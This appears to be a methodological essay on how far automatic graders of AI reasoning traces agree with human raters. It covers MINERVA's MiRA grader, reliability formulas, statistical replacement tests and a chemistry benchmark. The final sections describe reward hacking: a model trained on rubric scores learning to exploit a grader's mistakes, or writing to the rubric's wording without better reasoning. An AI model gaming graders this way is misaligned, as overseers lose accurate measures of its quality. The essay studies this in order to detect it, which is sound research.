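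Raters can improve instructions more directly by scoring a few traces separately, discussing their differences and rewriting whatever was unclear, as the psychiatrists in Xiao and colleagues' study did in their pilot round. Researchers should then measure agreement on new traces, because the raters have already settled their differences on the old ones.

Scored examples are the closest equivalent for automatic graders, and their results are mixed. In *Autorubric*'s chemistry test, adding five examples raised agreement with human verdicts from 78.0% to 80.7%; 54 verdicts improved and 32 got worse. In its chatbot test, removing the examples lowered agreement by 0.6 and 2.7 percentage points for two models and raised it by 2.1 points for a third.

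MINERVA's human raters had no scored examples, so giving them the four from MiRA's prompt would be an easy experiment. Nagrani and colleagues would first need to correct the hockey and hearts examples, which conflict with the written definition of logic. Otherwise, people and MiRA might agree more because they were making the same mistakes.

### More raters

Averaging several people's scores reduces the effect of each person's random errors. The *Spearman–Brown formula* gives the reliability of an average of k raters' scores as kR / (1 + (k − 1)R), where R is the reliability of a single rater. With R = 0.4 and three raters, the average has a reliability of 0.67. The last column of the table is the square root of the reliability, which is the reliability ceiling for a grader with no random error of its own.

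| Raters per trace | Reliability of the average | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 14 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Adding a second rater raises reliability by 0.17, while going from six raters to 14 raises it by only 0.10. Having six raters score each of 200 traces would require 1,200 sets of scores.

Averaging scores from more raters can greatly increase a grader's correlation with them, even if the grader doesn't change. MiRA's correlation for logic in the conference version was 0.41. If each trace had one rater with a reliability of 0.4, averaging six such raters would raise the reliability to 0.8 and the expected correlation to 0.41 × √(0.8 / 0.4), or about 0.58.

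The formula assumes that raters are equally reliable and make independent errors. If they all trust the same mistaken reference trace, their average score will reflect that mistake however many raters there are. Averaging also doesn't reduce the disagreement between any two raters, so it doesn't fix a vague criterion.

Repeating an automatic grader helps less, because its errors tend to recur. When Xie and colleagues ran their grader ten times on the same ten solutions, its verdicts agreed with each other 98.3% of the time and with people's 89.3% of the time. Most of its errors were therefore probably not random, so averaging would not remove them. In the chatbot test in *Autorubric*, combining three or five runs of Gemini 3 Flash improved its match with the reference labels by at most 1.1 percentage points. A panel of three different models did worse than Gemini alone (57.1% against 60.4%),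 probably because the two weaker models could outvote it.

### When agreement rises for the wrong reason

Raters can agree more on a criterion because it no longer covers the difficult part. Criteria that depend on a reference are especially prone to this, since a trace can take a valid route that the reference does not. In the hockey question, the reference solver learns from a replay that an apparent shot was really a third pass. A viewer who spots the deflection during live play doesn't need the replay. If a checklist item required the trace to mention the replay, every rater would agree to fail this viewer's trace.

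Both routes would satisfy an item that only required the trace to count the deflected shot as a pass. In general, items should name the facts that the answer depends on and leave out how the reference's writer found them. Nagrani and colleagues are probably right that video questions leave less room for different routes than mathematics does, but this example shows that they leave some.

In Xie and colleagues' study, solutions with correct answers satisfied only 74.2% of the items about recommended steps. Some of these solutions must have skipped steps or got them wrong, but others may have used a different method. To avoid tying the items to one method, the researchers had GPT-5 compare several solutions before it wrote the items. They acknowledge that the items may still favour the methods GPT-5 tends to use.

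StepSTEM gives 72 of its 283 problems more than one reference solution and uses whichever gives the highest score. One problem asks for the angular momentum of two rotating masses. The first reference solution calculates it separately for each mass, and the second uses the inertia tensor, which describes how the mass of the whole system is distributed. Two models solved the problem correctly by different methods, and each got credit for matching one of the references. However, experts have to find and check every extra solution, and they may still miss some valid ones.

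Extra references don't help when all of them share a requirement that some valid solutions don't meet. StepSTEM's reference solutions average 7.2 steps, of which 3.3 are images, and a model that writes only text gets no credit for the image steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 38.3% of the problems that have text answers, and its reasoning score was 38.1. Bagel, an open model that can draw, correctly answered 4.8% of them and got a reasoning score of 47.4. The score is defensible as a measure of reasoning with pictures, but as a general measure of reasoning it ranks these two models in the wrong order.

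The best way to catch a criterion that has become too narrow is to have people review passes and failures separately, as Li and colleagues did. Their original rules wrongly failed 13 of 40 traces and wrongly passed only one. A single agreement figure would not have shown that nearly all the errors were wrongful failures.

Graders can also agree on an item without paying much attention to the trace, if the item's wording suggests the verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict an automatic grader's verdicts on answers to health questions. The classifier saw only the text of each item, not the answer, but predicted the verdicts better than chance. Some of this predictability is harmless, because some items are simply hard to satisfy. For example, many answers will predictably fail an item that requires both the right drug and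 the right starting dose.

Bagaria and colleagues tested whether a grader's verdicts changed when they should. They had another model write two answers for each rubric item, one that satisfied it and one that violated it. The grader's verdict changed as expected in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When they kept the answer and reversed the meaning of the item, the verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. Some of the rewritten answers and items may have been faulty, and the grader was Qwen2.5-7B, a small, old model. Newer graders may do much better, and the test is easy to repeat on them.

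MINERVA's current rubric largely avoids the problem of graders guessing verdicts from an item's wording. It applies the same four criteria to every trace, so their wording can't explain why one trace scores higher than another. The problem would arise if researchers replaced the rubric with items written for each question in the dataset. They could measure it by giving the grader each item without a trace and checking how often its guesses match the human verdicts. If the grader does hardly any better with the trace, its agreement with people comes mostly from the wording of the items.

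## When may a criterion be scored automatically?

An automatic grader can replace people on a criterion when its scores are accurate enough for the intended use. Ranking eight models requires less accuracy than rejecting individual bad traces, reporting how good a model's reasoning is, or training a model on the scores. Researchers have several rules for deciding when a grader agrees with people well enough, but a grader that passes a rule suited to one use may be unfit for another.

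### Fixed thresholds

Testing organisations had to decide when to score essays automatically long before language models could grade them. In *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012) proposed guidelines for high-stakes tests in which automatic scores complement human ones. Agreement with human scores is only one of the five kinds of evidence they call for. The others are evidence that the scoring method suits the test's purpose, that its scores relate to independent measures, that it works across different tasks, and that its use has acceptable consequences for test-takers, including subgroups.

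Essay-scoring programmes commonly use fixed thresholds for agreement. The automatic grader's quadratic weighted kappa and correlation with human scores should be at least 0.70, and no more than 0.10 below the values between two human raters. The average automatic and human scores should also be within 0.15 standard deviations of each other.

In MINERVA's May 2025 preprint, MiRA meets both the correlation and average-score thresholds only on the temporal criterion. On completeness, its average is close enough to the human one, but its correlation is far too low. On perception and logic, it misses both thresholds. The preprint gives no standard deviations, but even with the widest spread that a three-point scale allows, MiRA's averages would differ from the human ones by at least 0.28 standard deviations for perception and 0.19 for logic. In the October 2025 conference version, the temporal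 criterion is again the only one with a correlation above 0.70. Neither version reports how well the human raters agreed with each other, so the comparison with two people can't be made.

A correlation of 0.70 means the grader's scores account for about half of the variance in the human scores. Using the same threshold for every criterion assumes the human scores are always reliable enough for a good grader to reach it. If their reliability is below 0.49, the reliability ceiling is below 0.70, and a grader may fail mainly because the human scores are unreliable.

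### Replacing one rater

Another approach is to check whether the grader does as well as the person it would replace. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) provides a statistical test for this, which needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. Researchers leave out one rater at a time and check whether the grader or that rater comes closer to the other raters' scores.

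Suppose three people give a trace 2, 2 and 1 for logic, and the grader gives it 2. The grader does better than the third person, because it matches both of the other people's scores and the third person matches neither. It ties with the first person, because each matches one of the other two scores. A tie counts in favour of both.

Over all the traces, this gives two shares for each person. ρᶠ is how often the grader did at least as well as the person, and ρʰ is how often the person did at least as well as the grader. The grader beats that person if

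ρᶠ > ρʰ − ε

by more than chance would explain. The allowance ε reflects the fact that automatic scores are cheaper. With ε = 0.1, a grader with a share of 0.75 could beat a person with a share of 0.80. The grader passes the test if it beats at least half of the raters, after a correction for making several comparisons. A pass therefore means that the grader is good enough for its price, which is a weaker claim than that it is as good as a person.

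The allowance makes the test too easy to pass when nearly all the traces get the same score. If each person gives full marks to 95% of the traces, a grader that gives full marks to every trace will do worse than any one person on at most 5% of them. This is within an allowance of 10%, so with enough traces the grader would pass without reading any of them. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified test for such uneven scores.

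The test also requires the same people to score every item, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. A program repeatedly draws a random sample of items and at least three human scores for each. It then replaces one of the human scores for each item with the grader's and compares Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human and mixed panels. By default, the grader passes if replacing a person raises disagreement, defined as 1 − alpha, by no more than 10% in at least 95% of the samples.

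If the human alpha is 0.60, for example, disagreement can rise from 0.40 to 0.44, so the mixed panel's alpha must be at least 0.56. If the human alpha is 0.20, the mixed panel's alpha must be at least 0.12. The test allows a larger drop in alpha when people agree less, and Omar and colleagues recommend it only when the human alpha is at least 0.2.

Alpha is sensitive to strictness, so this test can catch graders that a correlation would miss. If three people all give rater A's scores from the earlier example, replacing one of them with the stricter rater B lowers alpha from 1 to 0.33. B would fail the test by a wide margin even though B's scores correlate perfectly with A's.

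Omar and colleagues tested 18 language models on 20 datasets, though not every model on every dataset. With the default prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 cases (35%). With the best of several prompts for each model and dataset, they passed in 95 (47%). The second figure is probably somewhat too high, since trying several prompts gives each model more chances to pass by luck.

Both tests compare the grader with particular human raters, so a grader that shares their mistakes can pass. Passing shows only that the grader can replace one typical rater, not the more reliable average of several.

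### A chemistry study with three rules

*Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) combined a fixed threshold with comparisons between people. Ten language models had to identify which of 20 possible mechanisms was behind a simulated chemical reaction. In each of up to five rounds, the model chose the starting concentrations of the catalyst, the substrate (the substance that reacts) and the product. A program then simulated the experiment and reported how well each mechanism fitted all the data so far. The benchmark has 200 such reactions.

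The researchers scored the models' reasoning on four criteria, using a scale from 0 to 2 like MINERVA's. Unlike MINERVA, they wrote a separate description of each score for each criterion.

| Criterion | What a trace must do to get a 2 |
|---|---|
| Belief update | Name the mechanisms that best fit the latest results |
| Hypothesis discrimination | Identify the specific chemical steps or states in which they differ |
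| Experiment design | Propose an experiment that directly tests this difference |
| Predictive reasoning | Predict different observable results for different mechanisms |

In one trace, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to choose between a mechanism that needs a second substrate molecule and two that need an activated catalyst. It proposed an experiment with very little substrate and predicted that the reaction would stall under the first mechanism but continue under the others. The trace got full marks on all four criteria. Mistral Large 3 correctly noted that its two leading mechanisms differed in whether the catalyst's activation was reversible. But it proposed adding some product, which doesn't directly test this, and predicted only that the product might matter under one mechanism and not the other. It got a 1 for both design and prediction.

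GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 graded 120 traces from each model, scoring each criterion in a separate request. Kuroki and colleagues averaged the two graders' scores but excluded any score a grader gave its own traces.

To check the graders, two researchers with expertise in chemistry independently scored 60 traces, six from each model. They were labmates of the study's authors, but they did not know which model had written a trace or how the graders had scored it. They scored only experiment design and predictive reasoning, the two criteria on which models differed most. Kuroki and colleagues then applied three rules:

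1. The graders' average scores for the ten models should have a Spearman correlation of at least 0.70 with each person's averages.
2. These correlations should compare well with the correlation between the two people's averages.
3. For individual traces, the graders should also agree with each person about as well as the two people agree with each other.

| Criterion | Level | Two people | First person and graders | Second person and graders |
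|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive reasoning | Models | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Predictive reasoning | Traces | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Experiment design | Models | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Experiment design | Traces | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |

Predictive reasoning met all three rules. For experiment design, one of the two model-level correlations was below 0.70. On individual traces, the graders agreed with each person less than the two people agreed with each other. The model-level correlation between the two people was also too uncertain to serve as a standard, with a 95% interval from −0.26 to 0.91. Kuroki and colleagues call the evidence for this criterion positive but less consistent, which is fair.

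The pass for predictive reasoning is uncertain. With only ten models, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.86 starts at 0.46, so the true value could be well below the threshold. The second and third rules state no margin, so the researchers had to judge what counts as comparing well. A test like the one by Omar and colleagues would have required them to choose a margin in advance.

The other two criteria had a weaker check, in which one author scored 30 traces. For belief update, the author's scores on individual traces had a correlation of only 0.28 with the graders' scores, but differed from them by an average of 0.25 points. Nearly all the traces had high scores, so Kuroki and colleagues are right to rely on the size of the differences instead of the correlation.

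They also looked at traces on which both graders gave the same extreme score, leaving out traces written by either grader. Both graders gave 21 traces a 2 for experiment design, and each chemist gave the same score to 20 of them. A research team could therefore consider accepting a 2 when both graders give it and having people score the rest. It would first need to know how often the chemists gave a 2 overall, because agreement this high would be easy to reach if most traces deserve a 2. No trace got a 0 for design from both graders, so the study doesn't show whether people would agree with such low scores.

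The graders' scores for experiment design correlated at 0.92 with how often the models identified the right mechanism, compared with 0.74 for predictive reasoning, even though experiment design had less consistent human support. Williamson and colleagues ask for this kind of independent evidence, but it is weak with ten models of very different ability. A generally better model would probably write more convincing plans and also identify more mechanisms, even if the graders couldn't tell a useful experiment from a useless one. The graders saw only the written reasoning, not how much the experiment revealed.

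### Ranking models and judging traces

A grader can rank models well and still be poor at judging single traces. In a separate comparison with 40 traces per model, the two chemistry graders' scores for experiment design had a correlation of 0.98 across models but only 0.55 across traces. Averaging explains most of the difference, because random errors largely cancel out over many traces.

Suppose that, in both the human and the automatic scores, differences between models produce a variance of 0.1 and differences between traces from the same model produce a variance of 0.4. Suppose also that the automatic grader can't tell a model's good traces from its bad ones, so the two sets of scores are uncorrelated within each model. The correlation across individual traces is then 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2. Averaging 40 traces per model divides the 0.4 by 40, which raises the correlation to 0.1 / (0.1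 + 0.01), or about 0.91.

This grader would be useful for ranking models, but not for choosing the best of several traces from one model or warning a user that a particular answer has bad reasoning behind it. For the last two uses, researchers need to check agreement on individual traces, separately for each model.

Averaging also doesn't remove systematic errors. If a grader tends to give longer traces higher scores, a model that writes long traces will keep its advantage no matter how many traces the grader scores.

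### The right order at the wrong level

Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, give the example of a worker who rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more is acceptable. An automatic grader puts the summaries in the same order but rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The worker therefore accepts three summaries and the grader accepts none.

Lyu and Thompson found the same problem in practice. They compared 33 automatic graders, which differed in model, prompt and training, with 4,501 ratings by people experienced in the relevant occupation. Every grader ranked pairs of responses better than chance, and 25 ranked at least 60% of pairs correctly, counting ties as half. But the workers found 61.1% of the responses acceptable, while the share that each grader accepted ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. Most graders were too strict, and Claude Opus 4.7's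 scores averaged 3.23 points below the workers'.

A grader with an accurate average score can still get the share of acceptable responses wrong. One version of GPT-OSS-120B had an average only 0.12 points above the workers', but it accepted about 17 percentage points more responses. Its scores were less spread out than the workers', and many were close to the cut-off.

Researchers can correct the average automatic score by adjusting the scores to fit a sample of human ratings. In Lyu and Thompson's study, this removed most of the bias, but the adjusted scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. Part of the unexplained variation is noise in the human ratings, because each response had only one. Still, this adjustment can't add information about individual responses that was missing from the grader's scores.

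For MINERVA, this matters whenever someone reads MiRA's scores as amounts. In the preprint, MiRA's average for perception was 0.14 below the human average. Adding 0.14 to every model's perceptual score would correct the overall average, but it would correct each model's score only if the gap were the same for every model. Readers can't check this because neither version of the paper gives both human and MiRA averages by model for the same traces.

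### MiRA's total score

Nagrani and colleagues also give each model a total, the plain mean of its four MiRA scores. The table compares this total with the mean of the temporal and perceptual scores and with the mean of the logical and completeness scores.

| Model | Total | Temporal and perceptual | Logical and completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.75 | 0.685 | 0.825 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.625 | 0.815 |
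| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.57 | 0.405 | 0.74 |
| InternVideo2.5 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.555 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.515 |

GPT-4o leads o1 by 0.10 on time and perception but trails by 0.09 on logic and completeness, so their totals differ by only 0.01. Half of the total comes from the two criteria on which MiRA's scores tracked human ratings least closely in the preprint.

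The models' ranking is more robust than the gaps between their scores. Dropping the two weaker criteria, logic and completeness, and scoring only time and perception would leave all eight models in the same order. Using only logic and completeness would move o1 from fourth place to first.

Equal weights also don't give the criteria equal influence. The models' temporal averages range from 0.10 to 0.75 and their completeness averages from 0.31 to 0.88, while their logical averages range only from 0.72 to 0.86. Most of the difference between two models' totals therefore usually comes from the temporal and completeness criteria. Never giving times can lower a model's total by up to 0.25.

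Other researchers have used the total as evidence that a system reasons better. *Active Video Perception* reports a total of 0.84 for its search system and 0.74 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model the system runs on.

| | Perceptual | Temporal | Logical | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Search system | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The paper mentions stronger logical reasoning among the system's advantages over models that answer in a single pass. The system does score higher on logic than the older models in the comparison, but its score is the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Nearly all of the gain comes from the temporal and completeness criteria.

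The temporal gain may come partly from format. One component of the system must record a start and end time for each piece of evidence, so its traces are likely to include times where Gemini's might not, and including them earns credit under the temporal criterion. The system also answered more questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro (65.6% against 61.8%), which is better evidence than the temporal score that it finds the right moments.

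The same results show that models with different accuracy can have nearly the same total score. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 61.8% of the questions correctly and Gemini 2.0 Flash only 53.5%, yet their totals were 0.74 and 0.75. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a much higher logical score but a lower temporal one. It may have been worse at finding the right moments, or it may just have mentioned times less often.

### Showing the rubric to the model

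When Nagrani and colleagues added the rubric to Gemini 2.0 Flash's prompt, its MiRA total rose from 0.65 to 0.75 and its accuracy from 51.2% to 53.5%. They report the same figures in the conference version and suggest that reasoning along the four criteria can also improve the answers.

Accuracy rose by 34 questions out of 1,515. Some answers probably changed from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. If more than about 300 answers changed in either direction, a net gain of 34 could easily be due to chance. Nagrani and colleagues could count the changes from the answers they already have.

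The higher total could mean the model reasoned better, or only that it wrote down more of what the grader looks for. A rise of 0.10 in the total is a combined rise of 0.40 across the four criteria. The model's temporal average was 0.75 with the rubric in the prompt. If it was 0.35 without the rubric, adding correct times could account for the whole rise. The papers don't give the four scores for the prompt without the rubric, so the size of this effect is unknown.

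Kuroki and colleagues ran a similar experiment in chemistry with nine of their ten models. They told the models to carry out the four reasoning steps explicitly, including a different prediction for each leading mechanism. Scores for predictive reasoning rose for all nine models. Scores for experiment design changed less and in both directions, so there is no sign that the models chose better experiments. Accuracy fell slightly for seven models and rose slightly for two, but none of these changes was clearly different from zero.

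This result also limits what the human check can show, because the two chemists scored only traces written with the ordinary prompt. A model that knows the criteria may satisfy their wording without the quality they were meant to capture, and the graders may then agree less with people. Researchers who put a rubric in the prompt should therefore have people score some of the new traces.

### Rubric scores as training rewards

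A model is much more likely to exploit a grader's mistakes when it is trained on rubric scores than when it is only shown the rubric. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several traces for the same question, a grader scores them, and training makes traces like the high-scoring ones more likely. Any habit that earns undeserved points therefore becomes more common, even if the model was never told about the grader's mistakes.

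Using a grader's scores for training requires different evidence from using them to rank models. If training compares each trace with the average for the same question, a grader that scores every trace one point too low does no harm. A high correlation across models doesn't help, because all the traces come from one model. The grader must be able to tell that model's better traces from its worse ones on the same question, and neither MINERVA study reports whether it can.

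The published correlations give a rough idea of the risk. If human and automatic scores are linearly related with correlation r, traces that MiRA scores one standard deviation above average will have human scores about r standard deviations above average. In the preprint, r is 0.79 for time but only 0.17 for logic, so most of what a model gained by training to raise MiRA's logical score would not be an improvement that people could see. The improvement could be even smaller in practice, because training gradually produces traces unlike those in the human study.

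From the scored hockey example in MiRA's prompt, a model might learn to state the right total regardless of its reasoning steps. Both of the prompt's examples with right answers get full marks for logic, so the logical reward could mostly repeat the reward for a correct answer.

Averaging several runs of the grader would not remove its consistent mistakes, which are the easiest ones for a model to learn. Checking steps with a program, as Ma and colleagues did for video questions, gives the model fewer such mistakes to learn if the program's rules are right.

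For criteria that no program can check, researchers can have people score a sample of traces from before and after training, without telling them which is which. If MiRA's scores rise and the human scores don't, the model has learned to exploit the grader. Researchers need to repeat this comparison during training, because a grader whose scores matched human scores at the start may diverge from them as the traces change.
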